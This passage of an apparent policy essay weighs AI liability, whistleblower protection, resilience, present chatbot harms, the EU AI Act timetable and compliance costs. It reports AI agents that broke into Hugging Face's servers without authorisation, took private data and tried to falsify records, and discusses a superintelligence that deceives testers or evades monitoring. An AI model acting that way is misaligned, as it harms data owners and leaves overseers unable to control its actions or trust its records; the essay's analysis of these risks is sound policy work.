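Suppose legislators set *M* at $5 million and *F* at 3, and an incident like the Hugging Face breach did $5 million of damage. It would meet four conditions: the software acted as agents, it had broad abilities, some agents tried to falsify records, and they took private data. OpenAI would then owe $10 million × 3⁴, or $810 million. If a court also found the monitoring negligent, the bill would triple to $2.43 billion. An incident that met all eight conditions would cost about $66 billion. These numbers are only illustrative, but under such a rule a company could face a severe penalty well before a catastrophe.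 Hanson quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying he could see the rule "actually helping" if countries enforced it worldwide.

Both schemes fail if no small accidents precede the large one. A system that behaved well until it could seize control would give courts nothing to punish. Weil acknowledges this, and also worries that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the larger danger. He would base punitive damages on how much the measures that could have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the risk of the large one. Under existing law, punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award hundreds of times the actual harm, so Weil expects that legislatures would have to change the rules.

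Liability becomes a restriction when the law also requires insurance, which both Hanson and Weil favour. Under Weil's version, a developer that can't find an affordable policy, or enough capital to cover the risk itself, can't deploy its system. The insurer then has much the same power as a licensing authority. Another post, *Foom Liability*, says Hanson's proposal first looked like almost a total ban on AGI, but concludes that it is better than a pause. It suggests requiring the most ambitious laboratories to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. A large company might be able to meet that requirement, but a university that publishes an open-weight model could not.

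Companies may also withdraw a product before anyone sues. In 2025 Google removed its Gemma model from AI Studio, a website for developers, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that it had invented a rape allegation against her. Google said it did so because people were using a developers' tool to ask factual questions. Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* reports that developers could still build the model into their own programs. The case involved defamation and a letter from a senator, so it's weak evidence about lawsuits over catastrophes, but it shows how readily a company will limit access to a current model when the model's mistakes cause it trouble.

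OpenAI has supported a bill that would instead reduce developers' liability. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes the Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would limit lawsuits over harms such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. It would protect only developers that had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. A careless developer could therefore avoid paying for the kind of harm that Weil wants liability to deter.

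### Protecting whistleblowers

Employees work with models before release, so they can see dangers that no outside test will find. But an employee who reports a danger may lose their job or break a confidentiality agreement. Whistleblower protection forbids companies from retaliating and gives employees a lawful way to tell officials. The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act includes these protections, along with transparency rules and independent verification, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan.

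Whistleblower protections don't restrict software and place very little burden on a well-run company. They mainly help when people inside a company know about a danger that its managers want to hide. They help less when employees don't grasp the importance of what they see, as at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach. There may also be fewer potential witnesses as AI takes over more of the research. A report prevents harm only if the official who receives it has the power to intervene.

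### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think defences outside the models should be society's main protection. They call this strategy resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Resilience means acting before harm occurs so that accidents and attacks do less damage.

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the limits of safeguards inside a model. A criminal who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password might ask a model to write a persuasive email. The model can't tell whether the email is for fraud or advertising, because the request doesn't reveal the criminal's plan. Refusing all such requests would deprive honest users of a useful tool, while accepting them would help the criminal. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the attack without determining the writer's intent.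 Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about biological weapons, where they would rely on controls over materials and equipment.

They also argue that "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, makes society less safe. Knowledge of how to build models is already widespread and training costs keep falling, so governments would need ever harsher controls to keep the technology scarce. Scarcity would also leave more programs dependent on the same few models, and a flaw in one model could expose every program that uses it, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let computer worms spread. Fewer independent researchers could study the most advanced systems. If someone stole a model or found a cheaper way to train one, a society that had relied on scarcity would have few other defences.

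In May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor applied this argument to Mythos Preview and similar models. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* accepts that limiting access may help briefly, but estimates that this gains a few months at most before other models catch up. Narayanan and Kapoor call Glasswing "important but insufficient" and want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses as well.

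They write that resilience "does not impose costs on AI companies". This is true of DNA screening, which somebody else pays for, but less true of their full programme, which includes transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems and compulsory reporting of harmful events. They also admit that governments have neglected resilience because it requires money and cooperation from many agencies, whereas a president can restrict an AI company with one order. The Glasswing figures suggest that a few months is long enough to fix many flaws, but not if maintainers are already overwhelmed or hospitals don't install the fixes.

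### Defences against a system that plans ahead

Members of the AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. The group accepts that ordinary defences work against ordinary attackers, but argues that a stronger opponent could get around them. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* illustrates this with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad (the Israeli intelligence service) and everyone else. In the joke, a good password stops everyone else, but if Mossad wants your data, it will find a way to get it that has nothing to do with your password.

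The group argues that ordinary cybersecurity relies on three assumptions: defenders know that some of their tools, such as spam filters, aren't working against them; their enemies have limited resources; and the legal order survives no matter how long a hacker evades the police. A hostile superintelligence would violate all three. It could look for the one hospital or power company that had not installed a fix, or persuade an employee to let it in. The group therefore compares relying on resilience to relying on a secure web connection against Mossad, and would prefer to avoid making such an enemy in the first place. It still values controls on weaker systems, because they give researchers time to find something better.

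The first assumption is already weaker, because Anthropic used Claude to help search for Claude's own unauthorised attacks. There is no evidence that Claude hid anything, but a company can't simply assume that the AI it uses to monitor other AI is trustworthy.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that an organisation will give an AI system important powers only after it has done well in less important work, so a system that misreads its instructions will fail early. They regard deception as an engineering problem, and say that developers can examine a model's internal workings and that better AI also improves the detection of deception. They also argue that hardened infrastructure protects against both human criminals and AI systems that do not follow instructions.

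The July incidents count against the first of these answers, because the agents gained access to Hugging Face's servers without anyone granting it. But OpenAI could still shut the agents down, and it believes its usual monitoring would have caught them in time. Existing controls can therefore work against existing agents when companies use them. The July incidents can't show whether those controls would work against a system that understood the monitoring better than its designers do, which is the real disagreement.

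Their deeper reply is that such a system won't suddenly emerge from a laboratory. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the two camps wrote together in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI can match the best people at nearly everything only by learning from the real world, which takes time that society could use to strengthen its defences. They concede that if such AI arrived within a decade, their view would have failed or lost its usefulness. Both camps also predicted that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Claude Fable 5.2's results in black-hole physics suggest that progress on this point has been faster than even the *AI 2027* camp expected.

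Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some resilience measures could make a superintelligence harder to control. For example, publishing open-weight models helps defenders and prevents a few companies from gaining too much power, but nobody could recall those models if they proved dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

Despite their disagreement, the camps want many of the same things, including stronger whistleblower protections, independent audits, and governments that can follow what AI companies are doing. They also agree that AI improving rapidly in secret could be catastrophic. DNA screening and software repairs would not reveal such progress. Officials would need information from inside the companies, which they can't count on getting unless the law requires it.

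## Whether a focus on future risk leaves present harms unregulated

According to Premise 4, leaving current AI software unregulated avoids large losses without causing equally large ones elsewhere. People who make the argument mostly discuss the losses from regulation, such as money, time and useful features. Their critics reply that when a harmful product is left unregulated, the people it harms suffer the losses.

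A rule that covers only future AI doesn't stop a legislature from passing other laws to protect people harmed by today's AI. The objection is therefore mainly political. Critics believe concern about future AI makes laws on present AI less likely, because it takes up attention or because companies use it to avoid regulation.

### The reply to the pause letter

Three days after the Future of Life Institute published its March 2023 letter calling for a pause, four researchers replied. The letter had cited their well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, nicknamed "Stochastic Parrots". In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected that the letter dwelt on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and ignored what companies were already doing to people. They listed worker exploitation and the taking of data to build products,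 the spread of synthetic media that reproduces "systems of oppression", and the concentration of power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, is quoted in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* as saying that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

Gebru and colleagues replied that the letter addressed none of these harms. That was too strong, since the letter included a request for watermarks on AI-generated content, which they supported. Their main complaint was that the dramatic parts of the letter would draw attention away from the practical ones.

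Some critics of the focus on future risk wanted companies to label synthetic media clearly, document and disclose their training data and model designs, and take responsibility for their products' outputs. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as immigrants under automated border surveillance and workers traumatised by filtering a model's outputs. Most of these demands would burden current AI software without restricting it, so someone who only wants today's products to stay available could accept nearly all of them.

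The dismissal of future risk has held up less well. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, where Mitchell worked when she signed the reply. But the case for protecting people from present products doesn't depend on whether future systems are dangerous. Very simple software, which rules written for frontier models wouldn't cover, can seriously harm people. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) cites biased algorithms in the Netherlands, Britain and Australia that led to false accusations of benefit fraud against thousands of people.

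### Character.AI

Character.AI is a more recent example. Two former Google researchers launched the company in 2021 to let people talk with chatbots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, or design their own. Little more than a year later, investors valued it at $1 billion, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). In 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families also sued, alleging that the platform sent their children sexual content or encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence. The company settled five of the cases, including Garcia's, in early 2026. The settlements left the allegations unproven, and no court has ruled on how far the chatbots caused these deaths.

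Neither a future-only rule nor California's SB 53 would have helped these families. A chatbot can harm many children one at a time without causing any single incident large enough to count as catastrophic under SB 53.

Older laws that don't mention AI had more effect. In October 2025 the company announced that it would stop users under 18 from chatting freely with its bots. It first limited them to two hours a day, then lowered the limit until the ban took effect on 25 November (Fortune, 2025). The company said it acted partly because regulators had asked about what teenagers might encounter. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating seven companies at the time. Kentucky then became the first state to sue an AI chatbot company, using consumer-protection and privacy law, and Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* predicted that other states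 would copy it. Pennsylvania used its medical licensing law, which lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof that anyone was hurt.

If general laws on negligence, fraud and licensing already cover chatbots, they would still apply to current software that was exempt from new AI rules. This gives some support to the case for leaving current AI alone. But general law was slow, with about a year passing between Garcia's lawsuit and the ban on chats with minors. Lawsuits over deaths also come only after the harm has occurred.

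Lawsuits also work poorly against a company that runs out of money. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with between $50 million and $100 million in assets, and families who had not settled by then may have to compete with its other creditors. The filing doesn't show that lawsuits destroyed the business, although the company's chief executive mentioned legal and regulatory "headwinds". In a court document quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company, which had found AI entertainment expensive to develop, cited its high costs first, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Anyone who attributes the bankruptcy to regulation would have to separate its effect from those of litigation and high costs.

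The bankruptcy created a new problem because the company's assets included its users' conversations. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general tried to block the sale of those conversations. They counted more than 21 million American accounts, of which 2.1 million belonged to minors. In December a buyer won the platform with a bid of over $32 million. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the service will continue and that it will not transfer the accounts and data of users under 18. The outcome for children depended on officials who already had the power to intervene.

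### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

Some critics suspect that companies talk about future catastrophes so that legislators will ignore their present products. The best documents for judging this suspicion are about OpenAI and the EU AI Act. The TIME article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on records of the company's dealings with European officials, which Perrigo obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

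Three OpenAI employees first met the European Commission in June 2022. According to the Commission's record, they worried that the AI Act would class general-purpose systems as "high-risk", which brings strict duties on transparency, record-keeping and human oversight. OpenAI followed up in September with a seven-page white paper, writing that "GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" by itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. The company opposed an amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if their text or images could pass for human work, and said labelling AI-generated content would be enough. It also wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to check or writing job descriptions.

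OpenAI got much of what it lobbied for. The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the disputed amendment and gave the makers of powerful general-purpose models a shorter list of duties. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now told Perrigo that a new exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". It's hard to say how much OpenAI's lobbying mattered, because Microsoft and Google had pressed for similar changes.

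Some of OpenAI's requests were reasonable. A program that drafts a job advertisement for a manager to edit is much less dangerous than one that rejects applicants. OpenAI also asked to be allowed to make quick safety updates without waiting for a long official assessment, which would benefit users. The harder dispute is over who should carry the duties. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google wanted most of them to fall on whoever puts a model to a risky use. But a small recruitment firm that does this usually knows far less about the model than the developer does, and can't retrain it. For similar reasons, Gebru and colleagues wanted developers to be accountable.

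The documents were embarrassing because they contrasted with OpenAI's public position. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the US Congress for an agency to license the most powerful systems. Leufer complained that the company asked politicians for regulation and boasted about its safety measures, but rejected any proposal to make them compulsory. OpenAI replied that it had sent the white paper at policymakers' request, that the Act had since changed substantially, and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

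### Whether companies use future risk as a shield

The documents show that OpenAI resisted rules on its products, but they are weaker evidence that it used warnings about future risk to do so. The company met the Commission and wrote the paper months before it released ChatGPT, and about a year before its leaders published their proposals on superintelligence. The arguments Perrigo reports are ordinary for a company: its products are useful, it already takes precautions, and the proposed category is too broad.

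AI companies also opposed rules on the most advanced models. In November 2023, Social Europe accused them of lobbying to keep such models unregulated in Europe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and OpenAI also opposed SB 53. A company that wanted to use future danger to distract from present harms would have had little reason to fight laws about that danger. The record up to 2025 fits the simpler explanation that companies welcomed regulation in general but disliked most of the specific laws that would have bound them.

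OpenAI's behaviour changed in 2026. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company made this request after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI's Chris Lehane endorsed a California bill on companion chatbots for children and teenagers. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026), published the same month, describes how the company negotiated over a state law named after a teenager who took his own life after consulting ChatGPT. OpenAI was accepting rules on products it already sold, which is the best reply to the charge that a focus on future risk deflects attention from present harms.

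A company can also accept a law in order to shape it. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to get states to word chatbot rules so that some key products are exempt. The definition of a chatbot is a natural place for such an exemption. A law that covers only products sold as companions, for example, could leave out a general assistant such as ChatGPT, even though lonely teenagers confide in it. A company can win this kind of exemption without mentioning superintelligence, so legislators who want to protect children should probably worry more about how laws define chatbots than about talk of AI catastrophe.

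### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

The distraction argument can hold even if everyone involved is sincere, because people have limited attention and a story about the end of humanity might make a biased hiring program seem trivial. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments that tested this, with 10,800 participants in total. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis after seeing the data. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits, and then rated how much various risks worried them.

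The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Overall, people worried more about the immediate harms. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" take attention away from present problems.

With this many participants, the experiments would almost certainly have detected a large drop in concern. But they tested the weakest form of crowding out, since a person answering a survey can rate every risk as serious without having to choose among them. Reading a few headlines also differs from following years of news coverage.

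Legislators do have to choose which harms to address, because committees have limited hearing days, parties can push through only so many bills, and regulators have fixed staff budgets. Even if every voter cares about both kinds of harm, a legislature could devote its only AI bill of the year to frontier models. The survey participants made no such choice, so their answers can't show how legislators would behave. The answers do suggest that a politician who neglected present harms would have little public support for doing so.

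Campaigners against catastrophic AI risk may even benefit from talking about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have failed to engage the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to picture. They say concern about AI rises more when a message deals with jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, people who fear a catastrophe have a strategic reason to support laws on companion chatbots, because voters who already care about that issue may be more willing to listen to warnings about catastrophe.

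### Europe's two timetables

Legislatures' actions are better evidence than opinion surveys. The EU AI Act covers both kinds of harm. It sets duties for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful, and separate duties for high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who gets a loan or a benefit. In July 2026, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI changed the timetable for only one of these two sets of rules. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new dates.

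| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged; enforcement began in August 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |

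European duties therefore began to apply to developers of frontier models more than two years before they will apply to makers of hiring software. The dates alone seem to support the critics' fear.

The official reasons for the amendments, however, concern late preparation rather than superintelligence. The European Commission had asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for complying with the Act. They missed the August 2025 deadline, and the Commission said the delay jeopardized the start of the high-risk rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the amendments, adds that member states were late in setting up the authorities and procedures for checking products, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Companies had lobbied against the Act, but the preparatory work was also late.

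The delay will have lasting effects. A high-risk system already on the market when the Act's rules start does not have to comply unless its design later changes significantly, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A private employer that buys a program in November 2027 to rank job applicants could use it for years without it ever meeting the new requirements. The sixteen-month delay adds sixteen months' worth of products to those that may never have to comply. European laws on discrimination and data protection still cover such programs, but a rejected applicant has to suspect discrimination before using those laws.

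Cuatrecasas also reports that the Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start only after it confirmed that standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. The European Parliament and the member states' governments rejected this in favour of fixed dates. Fixed dates give companies certainty, but the rules could be delayed a second time if the standards are still missing in late 2027.

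The same amendments show that lawmakers can act quickly on present products when a harm is clear. They ban "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic sexual image, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect less than five months after the EU adopted it. It applies to anyone who uses an AI system for these purposes, even if the system was already on sale. It also applies to companies that market a general image generator without reasonable safeguards, if such images are a foreseeable result. It does not restrict other uses of the same generator, including medical imaging and art that depicts no identifiable person. Such a narrow rule has little effect on legitimate uses, so it is a good counterexample to the idea that regulating current software must take useful tools away from people.

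### Separate bills in California

California has mostly dealt with the two kinds of harm in separate laws. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk from frontier models. On 10 September 2026, Newsom signed a set of bills to protect children online. These restrict chatbots, for example by limiting the length of sessions (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Three weeks later he signed the law on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

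This is fairly strong evidence against the crowding-out theory, at least for a large state legislature with a full-time staff. Nothing suggests that passing SB 53 in 2025 left California unwilling to regulate chatbots in 2026. The deaths of teenagers probably explain the timing better than anything the state did about frontier models. Legislators tend to act on harms with identifiable victims, and catastrophic risk has few of these so far.

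### Federal bills that would override state laws

Unlike a state, Congress can pre-empt state law under the US Constitution, which means that a federal law can override state laws on the same subject or forbid states to pass them. A federal law about future catastrophes could therefore remove state protections against present harms.

The draft Great American AI Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, proposes such a trade. Large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, while states could not write or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)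 reports.

The number of state protections the draft would freeze depends on what counts as targeting development. SB 53 plainly regulates developers of models. A limit on how long a child may chat with a bot regulates a finished product, so it would probably survive. But a law requiring companies to train their chatbots not to encourage self-harm would protect children from a current product by regulating how companies develop models, and a company's lawyers would surely argue that the freeze applied. The most effective protections may be the most likely to be frozen, since filters added after training are often easier to get around than behaviour learned during it.

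A Senate draft reported in September would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming people. It could protect a teenager in a state with no chatbot law, so overriding state laws would not necessarily leave people worse off. Whether it did would depend on who could sue and whether the duty covered ordinary injuries or only catastrophes.

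The present-harms objection is strongest when applied to pre-emption, because a federal pre-emption clause can override state consumer laws, which discussing extinction does not do by itself. People who want only future systems regulated could answer the objection by supporting federal rules on frontier models that leave state consumer laws alone. Companies may understandably resist this because fifty different sets of rules are expensive to follow. However, that expense is an argument for uniform protections, and freezing state laws without replacing them would leave people without those protections.

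### Whether rules on present products prepare regulators for later ones

People who want to regulate current software sometimes also argue that doing so would give regulators practice, because an agency that has never inspected an AI company will not do it well if its first inspection comes during an emergency. The European delays support part of this claim. The EU's standards bodies and national authorities needed longer than planned to prepare for software that people already understood fairly well, and a new agency is unlikely to prepare faster for systems that nobody has seen.

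How much of the skill would transfer depends on the rule. Checking whether a loan program discriminates teaches an inspector little about whether a model can help make a virus. But officials enforcing the deepfake ban will have to judge whether a developer's safeguards reliably stop a determined user from getting forbidden output. They will have to assess refusal training, output filters and abuse detection, along with the known ways around each. They will also have to decide what they can reasonably ask of a developer that has published a model's weights and can't recall them. A regulator would face almost the same questions about a model that might help with a biological weapon, but with far less room for mistakes.

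More general skills should transfer too, such as getting documents from a reluctant company, running an incident reporting system, and deciding when an updated model counts as a new one. None of this helps with a system that can deceive its testers, the case that most worries people like Yudkowsky and Soares. After years of minor cases, an agency could also end up collecting forms that nobody reads. On balance, the claim justifies a few well-chosen rules on current products but is a poor reason for a broad and burdensome code.

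### Whether combining both aims sinks a bill

Some people who worry about catastrophic AI risks prefer to address them in separate bills from present harms. A bill that covers chatbots, hiring, copyright and bioweapons gives every affected industry a reason to oppose it, and that opposition might defeat the few clauses about catastrophe along with the rest.

House Democrats rejected the House draft within hours, Tech Times reports, and labour unions and consumer advocates also objected. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group thought the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Consumer groups objected that it would take protections away, so it did not fail because it protected too many kinds of people at once. The draft is evidence of the risk in giving up other people's safeguards to get frontier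 rules, but it is little evidence about how a bill that helped both groups would be received.

Europe addressed both present harms and future risks in the AI Act, which took more than three years to go from proposal to law, partly because general-purpose models became important in the middle of the negotiations. Combining the rules in one act also didn't keep them on the same schedule. Lawmakers later postponed the high-risk rules but left those for general-purpose models in place. California has moved faster with separate bills. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he didn't block any protections for children, and the legislature could return a year later with a narrower bill on the same subject.

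If the bills are separate, a legislature can pass the popular one and neglect the other. Because Congress passes few bills, supporters of a smaller cause may reasonably want to attach it to a larger one. They would lose less by doing so if the combined bill set minimum standards and let states exceed them.

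## What restrictions cost and how to weigh them

Premise 4 also assumes that rules on current AI software would be expensive. The total cost of a rule depends mostly on how many companies it covers, so a demanding rule for a dozen rich developers can cost less than a light one for every business that uses AI.

### Official estimates of compliance costs

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports from any company that planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or to acquire a very large computing cluster. The companies would have answered questions about their security and their safety tests. The department expected no more than 15 companies to qualify, none of them small, and estimated that reporting would take the whole industry 5,000 hours a year (Federal Register, 2024). At about $101 an hour, the wage that economists working for California assumed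 for lawyers at around that time, that is roughly $500,000 a year.

Rinehart's (2025) article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, reports that three industry associations told the department its figure was far too low. The head of a payments company put the cost at up to $815,500 a year for each developer. At that rate, fifteen companies would pay about $12 million, which is 24 times the official figure but still little for firms that spend hundreds of millions on a single model. President Trump rescinded the order behind the proposal in January 2025, so nobody could check either estimate against actual costs.

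Official estimates of paperwork are often wrong, in both directions. In 2018 Congress's auditors reviewed 200 of them and found one that was as much as $270 million too low and another that was more than 12 million hours too high. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers, and they estimated between 280 and 1,140 hours for each company in the first year. The official total, divided among 15 companies, is 333 hours each. The chatbots had no records of real compliance work, so their answers are weak evidence that the department was wrong.

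The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates the cost of a heavier set of duties, taken from the strictest draft of the EU's rules for general-purpose models. That draft required testing, outside evaluation, documentation and a quality management system. The estimate is about €820,000 for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1.34% of the investment needed to build it, and €1.4 million for one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, or 0.07%. The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, deliberately assumed high costs, including San Francisco salaries and a failed first evaluation.

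But the estimate also charged each model the full price of the chips, even though chips can be reused. If five models shared the same chips, the shares would rise to about 1.8% and 0.3%. A fixed cost also becomes a larger share as training gets cheaper. For example, €820,000 is about 15% of what DeepSeek's final training run apparently cost. The estimate also leaves out the cost of delaying a release, which could easily exceed the cost of the paperwork.

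Rules on ordinary uses of AI cost far more in total because they cover so many companies. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) puts the cost of the EU's high-risk rules at €100 million to €500 million a year, plus about €100 million for verification. It estimates that starting the rules before technical standards are ready would add €68 million to €204 million a year. That increase of about a third is based on a survey of companies that had signed a voluntary pledge on AI, many of which couldn't give a figure.

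The same officials estimated the cost of a much lighter duty, which requires companies to make sure their staff understand the AI they use. Roughly 223,000 European companies with ten or more employees use AI, so at €1,000 each the total is €223 million a year. If 75% of companies of that size used AI by 2030, as the EU hopes, the cost would reach €1.24 billion. The Commission proposed replacing the duty with encouragement from governments.

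California's rules on automated decisions follow the same pattern. Economists hired by the state estimated that each business would spend between $21,874 and $32,810 in the first year on notices and ways to opt out. They put the total at $835 million, averaging scenarios in which a quarter, half or all of 52,326 businesses had to comply. Rinehart objects to the averaging. If every business had to comply and spent the higher amount, the first-year total would be $1.7 billion.

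*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. These figures are compatible with The Future Society's. A €400,000 bill that might bankrupt a ten-person company is trivial for a frontier model developer. The compliance estimates therefore support exempting small companies and ordinary software much more strongly than exempting the frontier models already on sale.

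### Safeguards that refuse the wrong requests

Safeguards against weapons misuse require developers to use more computing power and lead to refusals of some honest users' requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) tested filters that check what users ask and what the model writes against a set of rules about dangerous weapons. On real traffic, the filters raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

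A year later, Anthropic described a version that needs much less extra computing in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026). A simple check of the model's internal activity screens every conversation, and only the suspicious ones go to a stronger filter. Anthropic reported that the system refused 0.05% of traffic and required about 1% more computing. Both sets of figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product, and other developers' filters may do worse.

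A law requiring the 2025 design would have made developers keep paying for computing they no longer needed. A law can avoid this by specifying the result, such as how well a safeguard must resist determined attackers, and leaving the method to the developer. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the research organisation LawAI, notes that scholars of regulation often prefer such rules because companies can look for cheaper ways to comply.

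An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused most often. A service that receives 100 million requests a day and refuses 0.05% of them turns down 50,000. A student writing an essay on the French Revolution will probably never notice, while a virologist without verified access might be refused several times a week. The largest known loss to users in 2026 came from the government's forced withdrawal of Fable 5 from everyone, not from filters.

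### Small developers and open-weight models

The American frontier laws are too new for good measurements of their effect on small developers. On paper, their revenue thresholds should keep the direct effect small. New York also exempts universities' academic research, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Frazier gives no figures to support the startups' complaint that revenue exemptions don't spare them the cost of compliance.

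The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, shows what can happen when a law has no such exemption. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites a working paper which found that the GDPR drove about a third of the apps out of Google's app store and cut the benefit consumers got from apps by about a third. The law covers almost any app that handles personal data, including those made by one person, so it's a better guide to the effects of a rule for all AI companies than to those of SB 53.

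The threat of liability can discourage inventors too. In a paper described below, the economist Joshua Gans cites a study in which patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a change that might have extended product liability. Patents are only a rough measure of useful invention, and some of the lost products might have been dangerous. But people don't miss products they never saw, so official estimates rarely include this kind of loss.

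Open-weight developers can publish a safety report as easily as anyone else, but they usually can't monitor how people use their models, and users can strip out the safeguards. A law that requires both monitoring and lasting safeguards would therefore effectively ban publishing weights, even if it never mentioned them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thought the benefits of open-weight frontier models for competition and science probably outweighed the added risks, but wrote that this could change with the next generation. Exempting these models means accepting that some safeguards will not work on them, while restricting them would hurt researchers who need to examine a model's weights and companies that can't send their data to an outside service.

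### A benefit that most proposals would leave alone

People who oppose AI regulation often point to medicine. A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women who had mammograms gives one of the clearest measurements of what a current medical AI product can do. For some of the women, two radiologists read the images without AI, as is normal. For the others, a program scored each mammogram for risk, and the radiologists used the scores to decide how closely to look.

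Gommers and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *The Lancet* as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. With AI, radiologists found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% without it, or about 67 more for every 1,000 women with breast cancer. AI did not increase false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the work of reading images by 44%.

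Almost none of the proposals about catastrophic risk would affect this program. The American frontier laws don't cover it because it is narrow software, and it plainly isn't superintelligence. MIRI's draft treaty would let hospitals keep it, although the training of a much larger successor might have to be monitored. The rules most likely to affect it are the EU's requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, which concern ordinary safety.

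The trial is therefore a good reason to avoid careless rules for all AI, but it does little to show that existing frontier models should be exempt. The benefits those rules could reduce come from general-purpose systems, such as the coding agents that fixed thousands of software flaws for Project Glasswing's partners.

### When adoption is hard to undo

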